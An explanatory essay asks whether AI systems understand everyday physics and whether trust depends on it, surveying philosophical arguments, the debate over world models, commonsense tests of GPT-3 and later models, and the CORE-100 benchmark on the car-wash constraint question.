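# Do current AI systems understand the physical world, and can they be trusted if they do not?

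## What would it mean for an AI system to understand the physical world?

Everyday physics, which psychologists call intuitive physics, is what people know about objects, space, force and cause without having studied them. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise people on physical tasks, generate video of physical events and steer cars and robots, so it matters whether those systems have anything like this knowledge. Some researchers argue that they do not, and that nobody should trust them until they do. Much of the dispute arises because people use the word "understand" to mean different things.

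Anyone who sees a coffee cup near the edge of a table knows that the table holds it up and will keep doing so if nobody touches it. They know that a small push toward the edge would send it over, but the same push away from the edge would not. The cup would fall down, not sideways, and the coffee would fall with it. A china cup would probably break on tiles and might survive a carpet, while a paper one would not break at all. If the cup rolled under the sofa, it would still exist. People also know about things that did not happen. If an elbow knocks the cup off, they know that the same knock would only have slid it along the table had it stood further in. Most people could not write an equation for any of this, but they know enough to move the cup away from the edge.

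### What each kind of system learns to predict

These systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers tune the parameters by having the network make predictions and correcting it. What a network could learn about the cup depends on what its developers have it predict.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context. OpenAI trained GPT-3,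 released in 2020, on hundreds of billions of words this way. After this stage, developers train models further to converse, reason and use tools.

After the text "The cup slid off the table and", a network will predict the next word better if it makes "shattered" likely and "evaporated" unlikely, so training pushes it towards sentences in which cups behave as they do in the world. But text is an incomplete record, because people write about the cups that break and seldom about the far larger number that stay put. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that text carries information about the world indirectly, through people who have handled cups. They think richer recordings of human life would carry much more of this information, but that the difference is one of degree.

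A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images, video or sound. One way to link words to images is to train a network on many images and captions to predict whether a given image and caption belong together. Training places a photograph of a cup at the edge of a table near its description in a shared vector space. Such a model could learn what "about to fall" looks like, which is hard to learn from text, but it would learn little about the fall itself from still photographs.

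Video generators have better material for learning about falling. These models produce video from text, an image or an opening clip. Developers commonly train them by adding random noise to real clips and having the network recover the originals. Footage of a falling cup shows it speeding up, hitting a surface and breaking into scattered pieces, but the cup's weight can only be inferred from how it moves. The network may also learn filming habits along with physics. If people mostly upload clips of cups near edges when the cup then falls, the network could learn that cups near edges fall.

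A robot controller produces motor commands. Developers often record people steering a robot by remote control, then train a network to predict the person's next command from the camera pictures and an instruction. Gato, a 2022 system that Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, learned from text, images, button presses and joint torques, which are the turning forces at a robot's joints. Such data could teach a network how to close a gripper on a cup without crushing it, which film can't show directly. But a network can copy an operator's movements fairly well without predicting what the cup will do. Recordings of robots are also much scarcer than text or video.

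None of these training targets is physics. A network encodes information about cups because doing so helped it predict a word, a matching caption, a picture or a command. That information could be the same as what a person knows about cups, part of it, or something else that gives the same answer most of the time.

### Performance, internal models and grounded meaning

The least demanding sense of "understanding" refers to performance. In this sense, a system understands a cup on a table if it answers questions about the cup correctly across varied cases. These should include china and paper cups, level and tilted tables, and questions about both what will happen and what would have happened if something had been different. The best evidence comes from tests that change a detail that should alter the answer, or one that should not. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework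 of roughly this type, in which what counts as understanding depends on the questions, answers and explanations one chooses to require.

However, any test is finite, and different processes can produce the same right answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation a tester could possibly hold with it. The table of replies would be too large for anyone to build, but a machine that had it would pass every test by looking up its answers.

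Many people therefore also want the answers to come from an internal model that represents the cup, the edge and the distance between them. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) attribute human understanding to concepts, which they describe as mental models of categories, situations and events that include knowledge of causes. With these, people can generalise from little experience, work out what would have happened if things had been different, and intervene in the world to check a guess.

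To find out whether a network has an internal model, researchers have to look inside it. Usually they train a small program, called a probe, to read some fact, such as the position of a cup, from the network's latent representation, the list of numbers it uses to encode an input. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it, so researchers also alter those numbers and check whether the output changes to match. They have done both with a language model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. According to a 2026 account in the Indian newspaper Mint, they found the parts of the network that stored the colour of individual pieces, and could change them. An Othello board, with its 64 squares and fixed rules, is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

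A more demanding sense of "understand" requires grounded meaning, in which the system's words or internal states connect to actual objects, such as cups, through perception and action. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the ordinary intuition that much of what the word "chair" means to people lies in their experience of chairs, including touch and muscle memory. Researchers can check whether a system has a camera or an arm, what data it learned from, and whether it picks out the right cup when asked. Whether passing these checks amounts to meaning depends on what meaning is, which experiments can't settle.

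A system can have one of these things without the others. A video game's physics engine has an exact model of every cup in the game but no senses. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs has perception tied to action but cannot answer questions about stairs.

### The philosophical dispute about meaning

The best-known argument against machine understanding is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers that are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle argues that running a program is not enough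 for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion, the only one that matters here, from the broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems.

The main reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. That seems a fair reading, since people can understand Chinese even though no single nerve cell does.

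Searle also considers a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which is closer to the example of catching a cup. He argues that the robot still would not understand anything, because the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and the man would not know where they came from. On this view, a robot that caught the cup every time would understand no more than one that always missed. Searle assumes from the start that the machine behaves perfectly, so his argument gives no reason to expect mistakes or to distrust AI systems near breakable things.

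In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since every entry leads only to more symbols. He proposes tying a basic stock of words to the senses through two kinds of representation. "Iconic" representations are internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto the sense organs, and they let a creature tell two cups apart. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish cups from everything else, and they let it identify something as a cup. Other words then get their meaning from combinations of these basic words.

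*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) replies that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. This runs into a difficulty that Coelho Mollo and Millière raise: indefinitely many networks of symbols are internally coherent, and something has to pick out the one that fits the actual world. Their reply to Harnad is better. Connecting the word "cup" to a stored image of a cup connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain how either comes to be about cups. They argue that the link to the thing itself comes from causes and history. An internal state represents cups if it carries information about cups, the system uses that information, and learning or selection shaped the state to do that job. They argue that some language models that learned only from text and were then tuned on human ratings might qualify, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor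 sufficient. They add that a system could have grounded states and still not understand anything.

The most often quoted argument about language models comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. They argue that a model trained only on expressions has no way to learn the relation, however many expressions it is trained on, because its data doesn't include the intents.

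Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut or a rope, can only reply with the kind of praise that earlier went with similar wording. When she writes that she is facing a bear, has two sticks in her hand and needs help, it cannot offer any. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear message.

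Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict visible failure, which can be checked. Their prediction has held up unevenly. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult. The argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller concede that a system could learn meaning if photographs or records of interaction were added, to the extent that such data reflect communicative intent. Today's leading models learn from images and human ratings as well as text, so the strict argument no longer applies to them. How much information about a physical object, such as the cup, the data contain is still an empirical question.

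Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, which asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. 51% agreed and 49% disagreed, though opinion may well have changed since. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that a test that reveals concepts in a person may reveal only a huge store of correlations in a machine. But they also note that if correlations on that scale ever provide all the abilities that concepts give people, it may be more sensible to call this a new kind of understanding than a lack of understanding.

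### Two definitions of a world model

The phrase "world model" causes a lot of confusion because people on different sides of the debate use it to mean different things. Mint traces the underlying idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and test actions on it before taking them.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats a world model as a record made up of persistent, stable and updatable "internal representations of some set of entities within some slice of the world". Examples include a database of people and their addresses, the list of objects, positions and motions inside a video game, and an ant's running estimate of its position, which lets it walk straight home after wandering about. A model of a cup would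 have an entry for it (on the table, near the edge, half full) that persists when nobody is looking and changes when somebody moves the cup. Marcus objects that nobody can locate such an entry inside a language model, or the procedure that updates it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses "world model" to mean a learned predictor of consequences. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an article for the French data-protection authority, describes the two jobs LeCun gives this predictor: estimating what perception leaves out about the present state of the world, and predicting plausible future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions. The predictor works on latent representations, so it can ignore what nobody could forecast, such as the movement of leaves on a tree. V-JEPA 2, which Meta researchers and colleagues published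 in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in the latent representations of hidden stretches of a clip rather than their pixels. Given a cup on a table and a proposed push, a system of this kind should predict that the cup will end up on the floor.

Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops the Genie systems, also uses "world model" to mean a predictor, but one that generates the scene itself. Project Genie, from January 2026, turns a prompt into a world that a user can move through, and each new view has to follow from what the user just did. Mint reports that the neighbouring aisles of a generated shop do not exist for the model until the user walks into them. For Marcus, that would come close to disqualifying the system, because it has no record of a cup in the next aisle, while someone who wants a predictor would see it as a limit on range. Ordinary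 video generators are a borderline case. Mint counts them as rudimentary world models, but Chatellier does not, because a viewer cannot try a different action and see what follows.

Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it has a world model, because one may mean a record of the world and the other a predictor. Researchers can test for a record by looking for stable entries inside the system and watching them change. They can test for a predictor by comparing the system's forecasts, after various actions, with what happens. A game's physics engine would pass both tests, but only for the world its programmers wrote.

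### Four terms for talking about trust

A system has approximate competence if it is right in most tested cases but there is no assurance that it will be right in untested ones. For example, a chatbot that correctly answers 95 out of 100 questions about cups has approximate competence if nobody can say how the five it got wrong differ from the rest.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. It can reveal that a system relied on cues in the test questions, as in an example Mitchell and Krakauer describe. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored close to human level on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct answer. When they altered the questions so that this cue no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level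 of random guessing.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. For example, a robot might set down a china cup unbroken 999 times in 1,000 on a dry, level table in good light, but that rate means very little unless the conditions are stated too.

Warranted trust means depending on a system because of good evidence about how it will behave in the cases that matter. A café owner who has watched a robot clear her own tables for a month, including busy hours, has some justification for letting it handle the cups unsupervised. A customer who trusts the same robot because it talks pleasantly about coffee has no such evidence, so that trust is unwarranted even if the robot never breaks anything.

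## Who argues that present AI only approximates intelligence, and on what grounds?

Researchers have worried about computers' ignorance of the everyday world for almost as long as they have worked on AI. Early researchers saw it as a practical problem, which they hoped to solve by writing down what everybody knows. The idea that nobody should trust AI until this problem is solved came much later, and the people who now hold it disagree about what is missing.

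### Attempts to write common sense down

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy wanted a program that could work out for itself the obvious consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. His example was a man at his desk who has to get to the airport. The program should deduce that he must first walk to his car, using sentences written in logic, such as "I am at the desk" and "the desk is at home".

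In the discussion after the talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed for a given problem. In choosing how to get to the airport, for example, a taxi might be cheaper than driving, and the right choice also depends on the time and the distance. He did not believe any program could sort all facts into relevant and irrelevant ones for every problem. McCarthy replied that he had simplified on purpose to study the kind of reasoning involved, and that adding complexity would be easy once the conceptual difficulties were resolved.

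In 1978 the computer scientist Pat Hayes proposed to set down in logic everything people know about everyday physics, under headings such as support, liquids, and inside and outside. He was too optimistic. Committee members were to divide up the headings, but the committee never met, and hardly anyone took up the work.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, went much further. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports about a million hand-written rules after a hundred person-years of work. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports tens of millions of rules after 2,000 person-years. To find the rules, Cyc's staff took random pieces of text and asked what a reader had to know to understand them. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows that the head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. So the staff entered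 that animals have heads, and then that an animal has only one, that two horses never share one, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life.

Cyc's software draws conclusions from these rules and can list every step. If told that a person sees their daughter take her first step, it can deduce that the person is probably smiling, using premises such as that people love their children and that a first step is an achievement. Its general method of logical deduction was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the team eventually switched that method off and relied on more than 1,100 specialised shortcuts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a few commercial uses, including a search for insider dealing, but by then neural networks dominated the field.

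### How common sense became a condition for trust

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis treat this old gap as a reason to distrust AI. According to the publisher's summary of their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), common sense and deep understanding would give us an AI we can trust in homes, cars and doctors' offices. Commonweal quotes the book as saying that "the AI we have now simply can't be trusted".

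In the New York Times article *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) argued that machines should start out with a grasp of time, space and causality. A young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out what the sharp holes are for and where to hold it. Marcus and Davis wrote that no AI system at the time could properly connect an object's shape with its function in this way, and that a household robot without such knowledge would not be safe.

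InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* argues that AI needs common sense, so that a robot waiter would know without being told not to hand a guest a broken wine glass. It also calls for sound engineering, an understanding of human values, and regulation.

A year later, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Marcus and Davis gave their clearest reason for tying trust to understanding. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) describes a prompt in which a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." When they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose the answer that the drink was safe. Marcus and Davis argue that nobody can rely on GPT-3's answer because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. This is their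 reply to the optimistic view that the model had the knowledge all along and the wording confused it. The argument is good whatever one thinks about understanding, because a person who already knows which wording gives the right answer doesn't need to ask.

### What the critics say is missing

Marcus thinks AI needs a stable record of the things in the world, and says that nobody can find one inside a language model. He blames many everyday errors on this lack. For example, one model described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British, a mistake that a system looking him up in a database would not have made. Marcus finds it astonishing that language models get as far as they do without such records. He allows one exception that looks solid, the model of the board in the Othello experiment. Language models struggle even with chess, which should be an easy case because its rules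 have stayed the same for so long. Marcus also cites a video generator that was asked to show two men playing chess and had one of them slide his opponent's pawn sideways across several squares.

These are real failures, but they don't show that a record is absent. A person who loses track of a blindfold chess game still has a model of the board, though it is incomplete or out of date. Researchers have found few such records in language models, perhaps partly because it is hard to look for them.

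Yann LeCun objects to text as a source of knowledge. In an April 2026 lecture, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports, he said that systems able to manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He often compares what a child has seen with what a language model has read. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company AMI Labs, gives the figures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second:

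16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds

5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large language model also comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun says a person would need about 400,000 years to read it, which is right at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

Since the two totals are about equal, they can't show that a child learns more from seeing than a model does from reading. LeCun's point has to be about what the bytes contain. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he grants that video is redundant but holds that it is dense with information about how the world works. That is plausible, though the byte count does little to support it. Children born blind learn through touch and hearing that dropped things fall, without any of this visual data. Like Bender and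 Koller's argument, the comparison applies only to models that learn from text alone.

LeCun's second argument is about action. He says a system that acts should be able to predict the results of its actions, and that language models are completely incapable of this. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a chatbot that says a dropped cup will break has predicted a consequence. His more careful complaint is that language models produce an answer piece by piece, when they should try out several actions in an internal model and choose the best. He makes an exception for mathematics and computer code, where reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols. As evidence that something is missing elsewhere, he points out that there are no domestic robots and that no machine can do what a house cat does. But robots could also lag for other reasons, such as a shortage of recordings to train them on.

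The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li describes the gap as a lack of spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Her company, World Labs, builds models meant to provide this ability, and its first product, Marble, turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes. LeCun and Li both want systems to learn from more than words, but they disagree about what the systems should predict. World Labs' models produce the visible scene and its geometry, whereas LeCun's predict an abstract summary that omits most of the detail.

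Melanie Mitchell, Krakauer's co-author on the 2022 survey of the debate, makes a more cautious claim. She writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that whatever world models these systems have, if they have any, "those internal models are not like ours". She accepts that language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical world. Her evidence is the kind of mistakes the systems make. In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details of this sort.

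Mitchell also points out that people learn by intervening in the world, out of curiosity and because they care what happens, whereas language models learn by predicting words that others wrote. Strange errors are fair evidence that a system works differently from a person, but such a system can still be dependable, and Mitchell doesn't deny this. She wants better tests so that people can find out what to trust these systems with.

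### The case that prediction teaches a model about the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues that predicting text well requires learning about the world that produced it. The Yale Review quotes him as saying in 2023 that a network trained to predict the next word is "learning a world model" that includes people's hopes and motivations.

Training a network to predict text pushes it towards keeping track of the objects described. Suppose a story says that Anna dropped a key into a jar, carried the jar to the shed and emptied it over the workbench, and that the next sentence begins "The key was now on the". A network that had learned only which words tend to appear near "key" might favour "ring" or "table", so it would predict less well than one that kept track of the key and favoured "workbench". In 2022, however, LeCun and the philosopher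 Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the end of the universe.

Sutskever's argument is a good reply to the claim that predicting words can't, in principle, teach a system anything about objects. But it shows only that knowledge of the world would help with prediction. A network may still learn a simpler pattern that predicts almost as well on its training texts. In autumn 2025, Sutskever said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. So he seems to think that they have a world model that works poorly in new situations.

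Mitchell counts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, among the researchers who have no doubt that training gives AI systems an understanding of the world. She quotes his 2023 remark that these systems would "be much more intelligent than us in the future". This is a forecast about intelligence, so someone could accept it and still think that the systems of 2023 understood very little about objects such as cups.

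### From a missing world model to a lack of trust

None of the critics sets out the whole route from missing understanding to missing trust in one place. The following is a reconstruction from their separate statements:

1. To trust a system beyond the cases people have tested, they need good reason to expect correct behaviour in new cases.
2. Only a robust model of the world can secure correct behaviour in new cases.
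3. Present systems lack such a model.
4. Extending present methods, with more data and larger networks, will not supply one.

Therefore, fundamental advances must come before anyone can trust these systems.

Nobody mentioned here disputes that whether a system can be trusted beyond its tested cases depends on how it handles new ones. According to InfoQ, Marcus and Davis think this matters so much for neural networks because the networks do well when new cases are fundamentally similar to the training data, but a self-driving car trained in one city may do badly in another. Mitchell also worries that systems that do well on published tests may do badly on new cases.

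The claim that AI needs a world model to be trustworthy is much more contentious. Marcus and Davis accept it for machines that people would use freely in homes and on roads. LeCun accepts it for systems that act, and told Gamble that learning to predict the consequences of actions is the only way to make such systems reliable. Lenat and Marcus, who are more careful about its scope, list 16 capabilities that any general AI needs if people are to trust it where errors have serious consequences, including explanation, deduction and broad knowledge of the world. But they add that calculators and calendar programs have almost none of these, and people know when to trust them. Mitchell's call for better testing doesn't depend on whether a world model is necessary.

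Cyc also shows that an explicit model of the world does not guarantee correct answers. Its deductions are logically sound, but most of its rules are only usually true, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that errors can build up over a long chain. If each step of a hundred-step argument held 99 times out of 100, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only about 37 times out of 100. But a person can read Cyc's steps and find the bad one, so Cyc's advantage may come as much from having reasoning that people can check as from having the model.

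Marcus, Davis and LeCun say that present systems lack a robust world model. Li makes a similar claim about three-dimensional space. Mitchell says only that any such model is unlike a person's. Sutskever rejects the claim if it means they have no world model, but his remark about generalisation comes close to conceding that they lack a robust one. Hinton, by Mitchell's account, would reject the claim.

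Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that more data makes for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". LeCun said in an interview that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to a summary in NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). However, they differ on which present methods are at fault. LeCun wants neural networks that learn from video and other sensory data, while Marcus and Davis want some knowledge of time, space and cause built in from the start, so they might see LeCun's proposal as part of the problem. Mitchell thinks that training on language alone won't produce intelligence like ours, which leaves open what images, video and practice in the world could add.

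Marcus and Davis's own conclusion is also narrower than the one in the numbered version. In the New York Times, they proposed either changing the approach or keeping it and greatly restricting what the machines may do. On that view, people could already trust a current system with a narrow enough job.

### What became of the critics' examples

Much of the evidence that systems lack a world model has consisted of simple questions that a particular system got wrong, but later systems have answered many of them correctly. In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy prompts that defeated GPT-2. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted most of them in *My Bet*, where he argued that larger models would correct such errors. In one, somebody leaves their keys at a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 had to say where the keys are now. It answered "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere".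 *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* later tested the same examples on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and found that it handled all of them well.

Marcus and Davis then wrote new prompts for GPT-3. In the best-known one, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in two with a table saw and remove the upper part. Marcus and Davis pointed out that people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off, that a door comes off at the hinges, and that a table saw is fixed to a workbench and can't cut a standing door.

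*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), Marcus and Davis's full record, lists 157 tests, of which they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game answered sensibly.

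The record also shows that a single answer could depend on chance. Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the tests for Marcus and Davis, put most prompts to GPT-3 twice, once always taking the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. With randomness, GPT-3 said that you would have to take the dining table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Their article printed only the answer with the saw, though it linked to the full list. Other errors were more stable. In both runs, GPT-3 suggested drying out a rain-soaked sack of flour, which would have to be thrown away.

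OpenAI kept changing GPT-3, and by March 2022 the model had stopped giving some of its odd answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation, to which GPT-3 had earlier given rambling replies and now gave the same sensible sentence every time. The title suggests that somebody had corrected known examples by hand. Identical answers are some reason to suspect this, but further training on human ratings could also make answers more uniform.

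Davis and Marcus reran their own tests on GPT-3 in June 2022 and acknowledged in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that the model had improved. They warned that a later version may fail a problem that an earlier one solved, because nobody designs or measures these systems to prevent that. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis published new prompts from the same weeks, most of which GPT-3 got wrong. He described the selection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 had answered correctly.

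*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, answered every question in Alexander's post correctly. The questions could have been in its training data, since they had been online for years. A commenter on the same post doubted that this explained the result, because the blog posts contained the wrong answers and no better ones. That objection is fair for those posts but not for the dining table question, where Marcus and Davis had printed the right solutions next to the wrong one. Learning from published questions can inflate scores. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

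LeCun made a bolder prediction with his best-known example. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. People later asked OpenAI's chatbots what would happen to the object, and the chatbots answered correctly. This doesn't prove that they worked it out, because LeCun had by then put the explanation into words in his interview. But he was probably wrong that existing text couldn't teach this. People often write about trays of drinks, loaded trolleys and cups that slide when a train brakes, and a system could learn from these descriptions that things usually move with whatever carries them.

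Marcus and Davis answered Alexander's retests in Communications of the ACM. They said his six examples were too few to conclude reliably how much a model had improved. He had also used only examples on which the original GPT-3 had failed, so his test could detect improvement but not deterioration. In Marcus and Davis's own record, the dining-table prompt went from failure to success between two runs of the same model, so anyone who reran only the failures would have seen an improvement even though the model had not changed.

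They are right that correcting known examples does not show a general ability. But their own examples are limited evidence for the same reason, since they had kept the prompts that a version of GPT-3 got wrong. A model's failure on a simple question reveals a gap, as they say, but not how common such gaps are or whether the next model will have them. The repeated improvement does count against anyone who said that models would keep failing a particular kind of question. To measure the general ability, researchers need to test both the old model and the new one on all of a set of new questions that nobody chose by looking at a model's answers.

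## Do chatbots use the everyday physical facts they know?

In February 2026, most chatbots got another easy question wrong. A Mastodon user asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. The right answer depends on a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that a plan must meet to work. Here, the car has to be at the car wash.

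Within days, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five chose "drive" every time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok-4, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 chose it on only some tries, and 33 never did. Most of the wrong answers gave the reason that walking a short distance saves fuel.

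Some of the right answers came with odd reasons. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so driving 50 metres pollutes less. It gave the same argument on the next ten tries but recommended walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

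Opper also had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". The others presumably know that a car wash can't clean a car that isn't there, but answered too quickly. So a wrong answer is weak evidence that a person or chatbot doesn't know this.

### Why "drive" can be a lucky answer

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might choose "drive" because the car must be at the car wash, or because it favours driving for this type of question. A tester can distinguish the two by removing the constraint. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that took account of the car should switch to "walk", while one that favours driving will still choose "drive".

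Li and colleagues built a test called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of this kind. The two versions of each question differ in one small detail. In one pair, for example, the word "couch" becomes "lamp", and a person can carry a lamp. They write pA for the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint calls for while the constraint is active, and pR for the probability that it still chooses that action once the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between the two:

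S = pA − pR

A model that always switches when it should has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0, even though it would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the car wash. Balanced accuracy puts the same information on a more familiar scale, by averaging the share of right answers in the two versions:

balanced accuracy = [pA + (1 − pR)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

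The model that always recommends driving scores 0.5 on this scale, which is also the chance level for a choice between two options. For Claude Opus 4.6, Li and colleagues measured pA = 1.00 and pR = 0.18:

S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

balanced accuracy = (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91

The people who rated the questions had pA = 0.96 and pR = 0.10, which gives a selectivity of 0.86 (0.867 before rounding) and a balanced accuracy of 0.93. Claude never missed a constraint that applied, as the raters occasionally did, but it was nearly twice as likely to act on one that no longer applied.

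Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, six of which are shown in the table. The last column gives pA for the 16 pairs that most resemble the car wash, in which some object has to be at the destination. Li and colleagues call this requirement a presence constraint.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | pA, presence constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
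| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | – |

This is much better evidence than the earlier lists of questions that GPT-3 got wrong, because nobody picked the pairs by looking at a model's answers. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and had five people judge each version. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They finalized each batch of questions before testing any model on it. Their own version of the car-wash question failed this screening, so it isn't among the 100.

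All ten models applied constraints that did not exist more often than they missed real ones. A test that includes only questions with a constraint does not measure the more common mistake, so it makes every model look better than it is. It also changes the ranking, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on pA but fourth on balanced accuracy.

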